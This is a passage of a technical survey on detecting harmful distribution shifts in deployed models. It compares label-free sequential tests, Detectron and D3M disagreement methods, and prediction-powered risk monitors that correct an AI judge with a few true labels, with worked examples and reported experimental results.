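The estimate is right as long as the model makes as many errors above the confidence threshold as it gives correct answers below it, but a shift can make these numbers unequal. The method also has no way to control false alarms.

### A sequential test built on an error estimator

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues developed a sequential test that controls false alarms under a stated assumption (*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, 2024). The test uses an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the input alone how wrong the deployed model is likely to be. They train the estimator on labelled source cases that the deployed model didn't train on. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting labels, because the estimator may only need to recognise groups of cases that the deployed model handles badly.

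The simplest approach would be to put the estimated errors into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas in place of the true ones. This plug-in test works only if the estimates still have roughly the right average after a shift, and nobody can check that without labels. Amoukou and colleagues rely on something weaker, the estimator's ability to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones. They set two thresholds:

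- A case is *high-error* if its true error exceeds the first threshold.
- A case is *flagged* if its estimated error exceeds the second threshold.

Both thresholds come from a search over a separate set of labelled source cases. In one example, the search covers the 50th to 95th percentiles of the true errors and the 10th to 90th percentiles of the estimated errors. It rejects every pair of thresholds for which 20% or more of the flagged cases are low-error. From the remaining pairs, it selects the one that flags the largest share of high-error cases, 72% in this example.

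The null hypothesis is that the share of high-error cases, averaged over the stream so far, never exceeds the source share plus the tolerance. In deployment, the operator knows only how many cases the estimator flags. The following steps turn this into a lower bound on the high-error share:

high-error share
= flagged high-error share + unflagged high-error share
≥ flagged high-error share
= flagged share − flagged low-error share
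≥ flagged share − flagged low-error share *on the source*.

The first inequality drops the high-error cases that the estimator misses. The second replaces an unknown share with one the operator can estimate from labelled source data. It requires the paper's Assumption 4.1, that flagged low-error cases are never more common in the stream so far than on the source.

To allow for sampling error, the test uses a confidence sequence for the flagged share and ordinary confidence bounds for the two source shares. The alarm rule is the same as in the test with labels, and if the assumption holds, the same argument proves the false alarm guarantee. One step of the proof in the paper's appendix uses the flagged share where it should use the high-error share, but this doesn't affect the result.

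### When the assumption fails

In the table below, the estimator flags 8 of every 10 high-error cases on the source, and 20% of its flags are wrong. The other columns show two possible shifts. The table's figures are shares of the whole stream and do not account for sampling error.

| | Source | More false flags | More missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, high error | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Flagged, low error | 2% | 10% | 2% |
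| Not flagged, high error | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Not flagged, low error | 88% | 80% | 70% |
| **True high-error share** | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| **Lower bound used by the test** | 8% | 16% | 8% |

The first shift could occur if a hospital starts using an older scanner. The estimator rates its images as difficult, but the model still diagnoses them correctly. Flagged low-error cases rise from 2% to 10% of traffic, which raises the total flagged share from 10% to 18%. The test still subtracts only 2%, which gives a lower bound of 16%. Subtracting the true 10% would have given 8%, so the bound is 8 points too high. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line is 15%, so the test will raise a false alarm once it has enough data.

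In the second shift, the true high-error share nearly triples, but the flagged share doesn't change, so the test misses the increase. Assumption 4.1 still holds because it limits only false flags. This protects against false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test detects harmful shifts.

Amoukou and colleagues argue that a large violation would require a shift that specifically targets cases with low true error and high estimated error. A smaller violation can occur without such targeting. Suppose cases flagged for high estimated error rise from 10% to 15% of traffic, and 20% of them still have low true error. Flagged cases with low true error then rise from 2% to 3% of traffic. The assumption fails and the bound is 1 percentage point too high, even though the estimator's flags are as reliable as before.

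The first inequality in the derivation also reduces the test's power. On the source, the bound is 8% but the true share is 10%, so even with unlimited data, the flagged share has to rise by 2 points more than the tolerance before the test can raise an alarm. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which compares the same lower bound with the source's *flagged* high-error share, here 8%, so that the extra 2-point rise is no longer needed.

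However, it also changes the null hypothesis, which now concerns only the high-error cases that the estimator flags. Suppose that after a shift the estimator flags all the high-error cases instead of 80% of them. The share of all cases that are both high-error and flagged rises from 8% to 10%, while the share that are high-error stays at 10%. With a tolerance of zero, an alarm would be correct under the new null hypothesis but false under the original one.

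In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, Assumption 4.1 held for about half of the shifts by the end of the stream. For the others, the excess of flagged low-error cases was often less than 1 percentage point. An operator who knew this excess could subtract it from the bound and keep the guarantee, but measuring it requires labels. The excess is a share of the stream, so it should be compared with the tolerance. Amoukou and colleagues instead consider it small compared with their permitted false alarm rate of 20%, which is a probability. Their experiments used a tolerance of zero, so under the second test even a small lasting excess could eventually cause a false alarm.

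### What the experiments found

The main comparisons were between the second test and the plug-in test. In one, a neural network classified photographs of celebrities and performed poorly on men with blond hair. Around step 4,990, the stream changed within a few steps to almost only blond men. The error estimator explained 35% of the variation in the true errors (an R-squared of 0.35). The plug-in test raised its alarm much later with these estimates than with the true errors. The bound based on flags stayed much closer to the version that used true errors.

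A larger experiment used four tabular datasets on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. Amoukou and colleagues removed part of the training data, such as most of the cases above the median of one feature. They then gradually reintroduced such cases in deployment, which produced 7,273 shifts. The estimators were weak, with R-squared values between about 0.10 and 0.26.

The table shows the average results. Power here is the share of harmful shifts that led to an alarm, and the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that were false.

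| Test | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases (second test) | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Plug-in | 0.67 | 0.41 |

The two rows use different definitions of harm because each test was scored against its own true-error version. A shift counted as harmful if that version raised an alarm, which made 2,971 shifts harmful for the flag-based test but only 1,218 for the plug-in test. A test with fewer harmful shifts to find will have a higher false discovery proportion even if it is no more prone to false alarms. Applying the averages to all the shifts together suggests that the flag-based test raised alarms on about 7% of its harmless shifts and the plug-in test on about 9%. This calculation is rough because the averages aren't weighted by dataset size, but it suggests that much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.41 comes from the scoring.

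The advantage in power was much larger on Folktables, a collection of US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They applied each model to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018, with the shift starting at step 3,300. They counted any rise in error as harmful.

| Test | Power | False discovery proportion | Average step of alarm |
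|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases (second test) | 0.48 | 0.019 | 3,727 |
| Plug-in | 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,945 |

The flag-based test still missed about half of the harmful shifts, although some of these may have been too small to matter. The first test, which keeps the original null hypothesis, had a lower false discovery proportion, 0.004, but it had much less power and detected no shifts on the house price data.

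### Monitoring models that adapt

Test-time adaptation keeps updating a model in deployment using unlabelled inputs. One method, TENT, adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident. Adaptation can restore some of the accuracy lost in a shift, but it can also make a model collapse and give every input the same label.

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues adapted the flag-based test to models that are updated at test time. They replaced the trained error estimator with a loss proxy, a score that needs no labels but should be higher when the loss is high. Their main proxy is 1 minus the model's confidence, so if a model predicts a label with a probability of 0.7, the proxy is 0.3. For a perfectly calibrated model, this would be the probability of an error, but the test only needs the proxy to separate high losses from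 low ones.

Schirmer and colleagues choose the loss and proxy thresholds on 1,000 labelled source cases by maximising the F1 score, which penalises both missed high-loss cases and false flags. After each update, they run the model on the same source cases again and recalculate the proxy threshold. TENT tends to make the model more confident over time, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer cases.

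Their lower bound applies to the running risk itself:

running risk ≥ loss threshold × (flagged share − flagged low-loss share on the source).

The loss threshold appears in the bound because each case with a loss above it contributes at least that much to the risk. When the loss is 0 or 1, every error contributes 1, so the bound doesn't need the threshold. For graded losses, multiplying by a threshold below 1 makes the bound looser. Schirmer and colleagues recover some power by testing the share of high-loss cases instead, which again changes the null hypothesis.

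They also replace Assumption 4.1 with a weaker one:

flagged low-loss share ≤ flagged low-loss share on the source + unflagged high-loss share.

The last term allows missed errors in deployment to offset extra false flags. In the scanner example, the condition would be 10% ≤ 2% + 2%, so it still fails. The bound of 16% is 6 points above the true share.

For a loss of 0 or 1, this assumption is equivalent to the bound it is meant to justify. The risk equals the share of cases that are flagged, minus the share that are flagged but correct, plus the share that are wrong but unflagged. Substituting this into the bound and rearranging gives the assumption. The assumption is therefore the weakest condition that makes the bound valid, but it offers no independent reason to believe the bound. It also becomes easier to satisfy when the model makes more high-confidence errors, which the test can't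 detect.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on images with a permitted false alarm rate of 20% and, in most experiments, a tolerance of 5 points on the error rate. They used four streams:

- **ImageNet without a shift.** The risk stayed within the tolerance, and the test raised no alarm.
- **ImageNet with the strongest level of added noise.** The test raised an alarm in fewer than 25 batches for every adaptation method. With 32 images per batch, that is fewer than 800 images.
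- **School yearbook portraits.** The model learned from portraits taken between 1930 and 1969 and met portraits taken from 1970 onwards. The risk rose beyond the tolerance, and the test detected it.
- **Satellite images from later years than the training data.** The risk increased gradually but stayed within the tolerance, and the test raised no alarm.

When the noise increased gradually, the bound stayed close to the one computed from true labels, so the lack of labels added only a modest delay. The corresponding bound from Amoukou and colleagues was much looser for the error rate, and Assumption 4.1 eventually failed. That comparison used model confidence instead of a trained error estimator, so it doesn't show how well their complete method would perform.

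The test also detected a collapse. Schirmer and colleagues ran TENT with a learning rate high enough to make the model assign every image to the same class. They raised the tolerance to 20 points so that the mild noise in the images wouldn't cause an alarm by itself. The test raised an alarm shortly after the collapse, even though it relied on the confidence of the collapsed model.

Their assumption held at most time steps, with some small early violations on the satellite images. The main exception was the unadapted model on the noisiest ImageNet images, where the assumption failed throughout the stream. The proxy threshold stays fixed if the model never updates, and Schirmer and colleagues leave better calibration for such models to future work, which is a serious gap for operators who use them.

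Model confidence was also a poor proxy for error with methods that adapt only a network's last layer. The bound became so loose that the test missed a severe shift. The distance to the nearest class prototype, a typical representation of a class, gave a tighter bound. But without labels, an operator might not have discovered that confidence was working poorly.

Even when the test works, it may raise the alarm too slowly for settings where late detection is worse than a false alarm. For these settings, Schirmer and colleagues suggest replacing the lifetime guarantee with one on the average run length. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses their method as its label-free baseline.

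Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking their assumption requires a labelled stream from deployment. An operator can test the method on labelled data from past or simulated shifts, but the assumption may still fail under a new kind of shift.

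## Can classifiers trained to disagree reveal harmful shift?

An error estimator learns from mistakes on source data, so it may be unreliable on inputs unlike that data. Another kind of label-free test trains new classifiers after the new inputs arrive. Each classifier must perform about as well as the deployed model on the source data but disagree with it on the new inputs. If such classifiers are easy to train, the source data don't determine how to label the new inputs, and the deployed model's predictions on them may be wrong.

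### From PQ learning to the Detectron

The idea comes from PQ learning, a theory that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020. P stands for the source distribution and Q for the target. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and produces a classifier that may refuse to answer. With high probability, this classifier must satisfy

share of source inputs refused + error rate on target inputs ≤ ε,

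whatever the two distributions are. Either term is easy to keep low alone, since a classifier that refuses everything makes no errors and one that answers everything refuses nothing.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a classifier that fits the training data perfectly. It then searches for a second classifier that disagrees with the first on as many target inputs as possible, with a penalty so large that a single disagreement on the training data outweighs any gain on the target. Rejectron rejects the inputs on which the two differ, then repeats the search on the rest until no classifier can disagree with the first on more than a small share. The theory assumes two classes, labels without noise and a perfect optimiser. Each step also needs about n² examples, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 training images.

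Ginsberg and colleagues turned this into a practical test, the Detectron. They start from the model's generalisation set, the inputs on which it performs as well as on the source, which is usually larger than the source itself. In one experiment, they trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees, so a batch of digits rotated by 30 degrees would be a harmless shift.

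Nobody can describe the generalisation set directly, so the Detectron probes it with the deployed model's training algorithm. New classifiers from the same model class, trained in the same way, should have roughly the same generalisation set. It should therefore be hard to train them to disagree with the deployed model on that set without lowering their accuracy on the source data.

### How the Detectron works

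Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Maximising this loss for the deployed model's label would produce disagreement, but the loss has no upper limit, which makes training unstable. Ginsberg and colleagues instead minimise

disagreement loss = −(1/(N − 1)) × sum of log p(c) over every label c except the deployed model's,

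where N is the number of labels and p(c) the probability that the new classifier gives to label c. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives no probability to the deployed model's label and equal probability to all the others. With two classes, this amounts to flipping the label.

The full training loss adds the cross-entropy on labelled source cases to the disagreement loss on the n new inputs, with a weight of 1/(n + 1) on each new input. If agreement on one source case earns 1 point, contradicting the deployed model on all the new inputs earns n/(n + 1), which is less than 1, so the classifier never gains by giving up agreement on a source case to disagree on new inputs. This argument is only a guide, because real losses vary continuously instead of awarding whole points. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5 percentage points.

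The test has four steps:

1. Run 100 calibration rounds before deployment. Each round applies steps 2 and 3 to n unseen source inputs, as if they were new.
2. Copy the deployed model and train the copy to contradict it on the n new inputs. Set aside the inputs on which it succeeds, then train another copy on the rest, up to a total of five.
3. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the n inputs that at least one copy contradicted.
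4. Raise an alarm if this rate is above the 95th percentile of the calibration results.

Calibration is essential because flexible classifiers can learn to contradict the deployed model even on unshifted inputs. The Detectron trains classifiers and measures their disagreement with the deployed model on the same new inputs. This biases the measurement, but the calibration rounds have the same bias. A simpler test would train on half of the new inputs and measure disagreement on the other half, but with ten inputs, that would leave only five for the measurement.

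A second version uses entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads probability over many labels. For each input, it averages the probabilities from the deployed model and all the copies, then calculates the entropy of the average. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares these entropies with those from the calibration rounds. The threshold for the test's p-value also comes from the calibration rounds.

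### Detection rates

Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on three shifts that lowered performance. On Camelyon17, a classifier that detects cancer in tissue images was 93% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 81% accurate at a new one. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. On the UCI Heart Disease data, they trained a model on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The probability that the model ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one fell from 0.88 to 0.70.

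The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which each test detected the shift, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column shows the best of seven other results for that sample size.

| Data | New inputs | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
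| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 10 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 50 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The Detectron almost always detected the shift from ten Camelyon17 images. Its advantage over other methods was much smaller with ten images from CIFAR-10.1. With 50 heart patients, a classifier trained to tell source from target patients beat the disagreement version of the Detectron. The heart disease comparison is uneven, because the Detectron and this classifier used boosted decision trees, while the other methods used a neural network.

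Disagreement was linked to errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the deployed model was more accurate on images where no copy disagreed with it, and its accuracy on those images rose as the ensemble grew. However, all three shifts in the comparison were harmful, so the detection rates don't show whether the Detectron would also raise an alarm for benign ones.

### What "harmful" means here

The calibration rounds use only unshifted data, so the 5% limit applies only when source and target are the same. Ginsberg and colleagues at one point describe the null hypothesis more broadly, as new inputs within the generalisation set, but they don't calibrate the threshold on any benign shift. The Detectron also has no tolerance. An alarm means disagreement is higher than chance would explain, but an operator can't convert the excess into a rise in risk.

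Their formal definition of harm doesn't use true labels in the target either. A covariate shift is harmful if at least two models with a low loss on the source disagree more often on the target than on the source. Suppose the deployed model and another such model, in a two-class task, disagree on 30% of the images from a new hospital. Exactly one of them is right about each of these images. The deployed model's risk may not have risen at all if it is always the right one, but its error rate is at least 30% if it is always the wrong one. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so the Detectron has the same limit as any other label-free test.

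The definition also depends on the model class. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points that a quadratic curve separates into two classes, and with two groups of new points, one near the training data and one far away:

- **Straight lines** are too simple for the task. Those that fit the training data agree on both groups, so the Detectron can miss a harmful shift.
- **Quadratic curves** match the true rule. Those that fit the data disagree only on the distant group.
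- **More flexible curves** can disagree on both groups, so even the nearby shift counts as harmful.

Ginsberg and colleagues argue that models too simple for their task usually also perform badly on the source data, so few people would deploy them. Even so, the detection rates may not carry over to other networks. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) ran the Detectron on a small network with three convolutional layers. With the standard weight, the disagreement version detected CIFAR-10.1 in none of the ten runs at each sample size, and Camelyon17 in at most one. The entropy version detected CIFAR-10.1 in 40% to 60% of runs but never detected Camelyon17.

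Saragih and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, since their network reached only about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That can't be the whole explanation, because networks of the same design reached about 91% on Camelyon17, close to the 93% in the original experiment. Ten runs give only rough estimates, and Saragih and colleagues were comparing the Detectron with their own method. But the results suggest that before relying on the test, an operator should measure its power on the actual model.

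Large networks have the opposite problem. If they are trained for too long, they learn to disagree with the deployed model on every input, shifted or not, and the test has no power. With samples of 100 images, the gap in disagreement between CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 was largest after about 50 training batches, although ten batches were enough to separate the two datasets almost perfectly. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the copies disagree with the deployed model on about half of the unshifted inputs.

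The test also requires a lot of computation. Calibration can take up to 500 training runs for each sample size, and each later test can take up to five more. The runs are short because each copy starts from the deployed model's weights. The operator has to keep the source data available throughout deployment, which privacy rules may forbid.

### Disagreement without retraining

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor that needs no training data once the model is in use. They call it D3M, for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It replaces retraining with random draws from a Bayesian model, which gives a distribution of possible predictions for each input. It works in three stages:

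1. **Train.** The developers train a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution over the score of each label. The deployed model's prediction is the label with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** They sample n held-out source inputs, draw 5,000 sets of labels for them from the model, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed predictions. They repeat this 1,000 times.
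3. **Deploy.** The monitor calculates the same maximum for n new inputs and raises an alarm if it falls in the top 10% of the calibration results, or another chosen share.

Because only the last layer is random, the draws would mostly agree with the deployed model. To make them more varied, D3M samples each label from the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, and can raise a temperature that flattens these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, used in every experiment except those on Camelyon17, the probability that a draw disagrees with the deployed model equals 1 minus the model's confidence. Apart from chance, the disagreement rate then depends only on confidence, so D3M can miss a harmful shift if the model remains confident in its wrong answers.

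Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version, which searches all classifiers with low source error for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. They assume that there are two classes and that the relation between inputs and labels does not change. They call a shift deteriorating if one of these classifiers disagrees with the deployed model more often on the target than on the source. For any other shift, the false alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training data grow.

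If the model class contains the true labelling rule, every shift that raises the deployed model's risk is deteriorating in this sense, because the true rule makes no errors on the source and disagrees with the deployed model exactly where that model is wrong. But a shift can also be deteriorating without raising risk, since the deployed model may be right about inputs on which other good classifiers fail. The guarantee doesn't limit alarms on such benign shifts.

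Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma that makes the two meanings equivalent. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the sum of the source error and an upper limit on the total variation distance between source and target. But disagreement can't rise by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change, so no real shift can meet the condition.

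The power guarantee also doesn't cover every deteriorating shift. The test may have little power if good classifiers can already disagree with the deployed model as much on the source as on the target. More accurate training makes this less likely, because good classifiers can then disagree less on the source.

In the experiments, D3M detected the following shares of the same three shifts:

| Data | 10 inputs | 50 inputs | 200 inputs |
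|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| UCI Heart Disease | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the Detectron's, because D3M had a false alarm rate of 10% and the Detectron's published figures are for 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also left out runs whose false alarm rate on held-out source data was 10% or higher, and they chose settings partly by how well D3M detected these same shifts, which an operator can't do before a shift happens. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

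Nguyen and colleagues also tested a benign shift, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to data from later half-years. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second experiment, they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the shift. Together, these results are better evidence of selectivity than the Detectron's experiments, but they cover only one benign shift, and the patients in that experiment may have changed very little.

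### From batches to sequential evidence

The Detectron and D3M each test one batch. If an operator runs a 5% test on a new batch every day, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. The operator can combine the batches by converting each result into an e-value and multiplying the e-values.

The first step is a p-value. With 100 calibration rounds, the p-value for a new batch is

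p = (1 + number of rounds with a disagreement rate at least as high) / 101.

Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang studied the conversion of p-values into e-values in 2021. Any decreasing function works if it is never negative and its average between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One example is

e = 1 / (2√p).

A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of about 2.2, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The lowest possible p-value, 1/101, gives about 5. The simpler formula 1/p doesn't work, because its average is infinite.

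If every e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier batches, their running product is an e-process. As with the bettor's wealth, raising an alarm when the product reaches 20 keeps the lifetime false alarm rate to at most 5%. Four batches in a row with p-values of 0.05 would be enough to raise it, since each has an e-value of about 2.24 and 2.24⁴ is about 25.

This condition holds if each batch gets its own calibration rounds with fresh source data, but that could require 500 training runs per batch. Reusing the same 100 rounds for every batch would require less training, but it breaks the guarantee. The first e-value is still valid, but if the calibration results happen to be too low, every later p-value tends to be too small. The errors then no longer average out across batches, and multiplying the e-values compounds them.

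For instance, suppose the alarm threshold is the 95th of the 100 ranked calibration results. There is an 18% chance that 8% or more of unshifted batches will exceed it. Suppose the true share is exactly 8%, and a bettor bets that more than 5% of batches will exceed the threshold. With the best bet, wealth typically grows by 0.8% per batch and reaches 20 after about 370 batches, which means a false alarm after about fifteen days at one batch an hour. The formula 1/(2√p) is less vulnerable, because the product typically shrinks by nearly a fifth with each unshifted batch, but the guarantee no longer applies.

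Instead of multiplying the e-values, one can take a weighted sum of them, with weights chosen in advance that total at most 1. This remains valid when rounds are reused because each e-value is valid by itself. But with 100 rounds and the formula above, no e-value exceeds about 5, so the weighted sum can never reach 20.

A better solution is to allow for calibration error in advance, as the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas does with its upper bound on the source risk. If the threshold is the highest of 100 independent calibration results, the probability that more than 5% of unshifted batches exceed it is 0.6%. The operator can then count each batch above the threshold as a loss of 1 and bet that the average loss exceeds 5%. Raising the alarm when the wealth reaches 23 instead of 20 keeps the total false alarm rate within 5%. The calibration rounds must use separate source cases, so 100 rounds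 of 50 require 5,000 cases. The heart disease data had only about 120 held-out source patients, so random samples of 50 overlap heavily.

None of these methods changes the null hypothesis. The product measures evidence that the data have shifted, so a lasting benign shift that makes disagreement slightly more common can eventually raise an alarm. If the operator has data from an acceptable shift, such as last winter's patients, they can calibrate the test on those data. The null hypothesis then allows that particular shift, but the test still includes no tolerance for a rise in risk.

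### What a language model would require

The Detectron needs a fixed list of labels, but a language model produces free text. If each possible next word counted as a label, two models that worded the same refusal differently would disagree, even though the difference is harmless. So an operator would first have to define disagreement by the property of interest, such as whether an answer complies with a dangerous request.

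If the language model itself acts as a classifier, the operator could fine-tune copies of it to disagree with its labels. One calibrated test would require up to 505 fine-tuning runs. Each run would also need source data, because the copies must still perform well on it, and an operator who uses someone else's model may not have the original training data.

Training only a small classifier on top of a frozen language model would take much less compute. This classifier could predict from a prompt and an answer whether the answer breaks a rule. The operator would retrain only the classifier for the Detectron, or give it a Bayesian last layer for D3M. But disagreement would then show that the classifier is unreliable on the new conversations, not that the language model is. If the language model began to break the rule more often in ways that every version of the classifier recognises, disagreement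 might not rise at all.

Ginsberg, Nguyen, Saragih and their colleagues tried these tests only on image and tabular classifiers, so the detection rates they measured are not direct evidence of how well the tests would work on a language model.

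## How much do a few true labels add?

Label-free tests depend on assumptions that can be checked only with labels. An operator who can get a few true labels doesn't need those assumptions. The operator can use a judge (a model that labels another model's outputs in place of a human) to score every case cheaply, and a small random sample of true labels to estimate how far off the judge is on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this combination in 2023 as prediction-powered inference.

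### Correcting a judge with a small sample

Suppose a deployed model has given 10,000 answers, and 10% of them are wrong. The judge scores all of them, and a human checks 200 chosen at random. The estimated risk is

average judged loss on the unlabelled answers + average of (true loss − judged loss) on the labelled ones.

Say the judge flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It then flags 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of all answers, which is 2.5 points too many. The judge makes the same mistakes on the labelled answers, so the correction averages −2.5 points and the estimate averages 10%. A judge that flips a coin flags 50% of the answers. The correction then averages −40 points, and the estimate still averages 10%. A poor judge doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise:

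| Judge | Average judged loss | Average correction | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (200 labels alone) | – | – | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Flags 80% of wrong and 5% of right answers | 12.5% | −2.5 points | 10% | 1.8 points |
| Flips a coin | 50% | −40 points | 10% | 4.2 points |

To avoid losing precision, the operator can multiply every judged loss by a weight, usually between 0 and 1. The estimate stays unbiased because the weight applies to both terms. The best weight for the coin is 0, so the estimate uses only the labels. For the better judge, the best weight is about 0.6, and the standard error falls to 1.6 points. Getting the same precision from labels alone would take about 370 checked answers.

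### A risk monitor with a judge

Guangyi Zhang, Yunlong Cai and colleagues built this estimate into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their judge predicts the label of each input, and the judged loss compares the deployed model's output with that prediction. At each time step, the monitor receives some labelled and some unlabelled cases and calculates

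step estimate = weight × judged loss on unlabelled cases + true loss on labelled cases − weight × judged loss on labelled cases,

where each loss is an average over the cases in that step. The test works as follows:

1. Before deployment, pair each labelled source case with its own block of unlabelled source cases. Each pair gives one unbiased estimate of the source risk. Calculate an upper bound U from these estimates by betting.
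2. At each step in deployment, choose the weight using only earlier steps.
3. Average the step estimates so far, and use the conjugate-mixture sequence of Howard and colleagues to turn this average into a lower bound L on the running risk.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + tolerance.

The weight that minimises the variance is

weight = covariance of true and judged loss / ((1 + n/N) × variance of judged loss),

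where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases per step. Zhang and colleagues estimate these quantities from the last 60 steps. Shorter windows worked better for abrupt changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

The false alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the judge. The judged loss has the same expected value on the labelled and unlabelled cases because both come from the same distribution. With a fixed weight, the two judged terms therefore cancel on average and leave the true risk, even if the shift makes the judge inaccurate. The weight can't depend on the current step's cases, because an operator could then raise it whenever the judged terms happened to increase the estimate, which would bias the result. As long as the estimates are unbiased, the false alarm guarantee of the label-only test still holds.

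This guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of each step's traffic, although Zhang and colleagues call it assumption-free. If the labels came from user complaints, the judged terms would no longer cancel. The same problem arises if the judge trains on the labels used to correct it, because it will look more accurate on those cases than on the rest.

The monitor also needs at least one label per step. If labels arrive only at every k-th step, Zhang and colleagues use the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps in between, which again requires the assumption about missed errors and false flags. An operator can avoid that assumption by treating every k steps as one long step and picking the case to label at random from all the cases in it.

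### The price of the correction

A corrected estimate can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a true loss. Suppose the weight is 1, and the judge flags all the unlabelled cases in a step but misses an error in the only labelled one. The step estimate is then 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the judge instead flags only the labelled case, and that case is correct, the estimate is −1. For any weight, the estimates range from −weight to 1 + weight.

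The conjugate-mixture bound requires values between 0 and 1, so the monitor rescales each estimate to

(estimate + maximum weight) / (1 + 2 × maximum weight).

With a maximum weight of 1, this shrinks every difference to a third of its size. After the result is scaled back, the part of the margin that reflects variance is unchanged, but the part that allows for rare extreme values is three times as large. That part matters most for large rises in risk, which a test can detect from few observations.

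Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay that includes this penalty. The table applies the formula to the judge that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The calculation assumes 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, a constant risk of 10%, a fixed ceiling, a 5% false alarm rate and the best setting of the bound. The maximum weight equals the weight used.

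| Ceiling | Labels alone | Judge, weight 1 | Judge, best weight | Perfect judge, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 steps | 390 steps | 280 steps | 200 steps |
| 9% | 5,800 steps | 5,500 steps | 3,900 steps | 1,300 steps |

With the best weight, this judge reduces the variance by 43%. When the risk is just above the ceiling, it shortens the delay by about a third. When the risk is twice the ceiling, rescaling cancels nearly all of the gain, and even a perfect judge shortens the delay by only about a third.

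### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues used 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. They allowed a false alarm rate of 25%, split into 20% for the target bound and 5% for the source bound. This is lenient, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm.

In their first experiment, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. The deployed model was a small image classifier, and the judge was a much deeper network trained on the same data. They also let a classifier judge itself, using a squared loss, which is lower when the model is more confident. A loss of 0 or 1 would be useless here because a model always agrees with itself.

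In the language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on questions from five benchmarks, including medical exams and common-sense reasoning. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model from a related series had answered wrongly.

| Experiment | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with labels and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images, separate judge | 600 | 800 | 760 |
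| Noisy images, self-judging | – | 790 | 760 |
| Language-model questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The label-free monitor raised no alarm during the first experiment. In a check on the language-model task with no harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below the permitted level at every step. Zhang and colleagues report similar results for a medical language model that gradually received questions from another field.

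Better judges led to earlier alarms on the language-model task:

| Judge | Fixed weight of 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With a fixed weight, the weakest judge led to an alarm hardly any sooner than labels alone, which took 530 steps. In the image experiments, giving an inaccurate judge a fixed weight could delay the alarm, while the adaptive monitor did about as well as labels alone.

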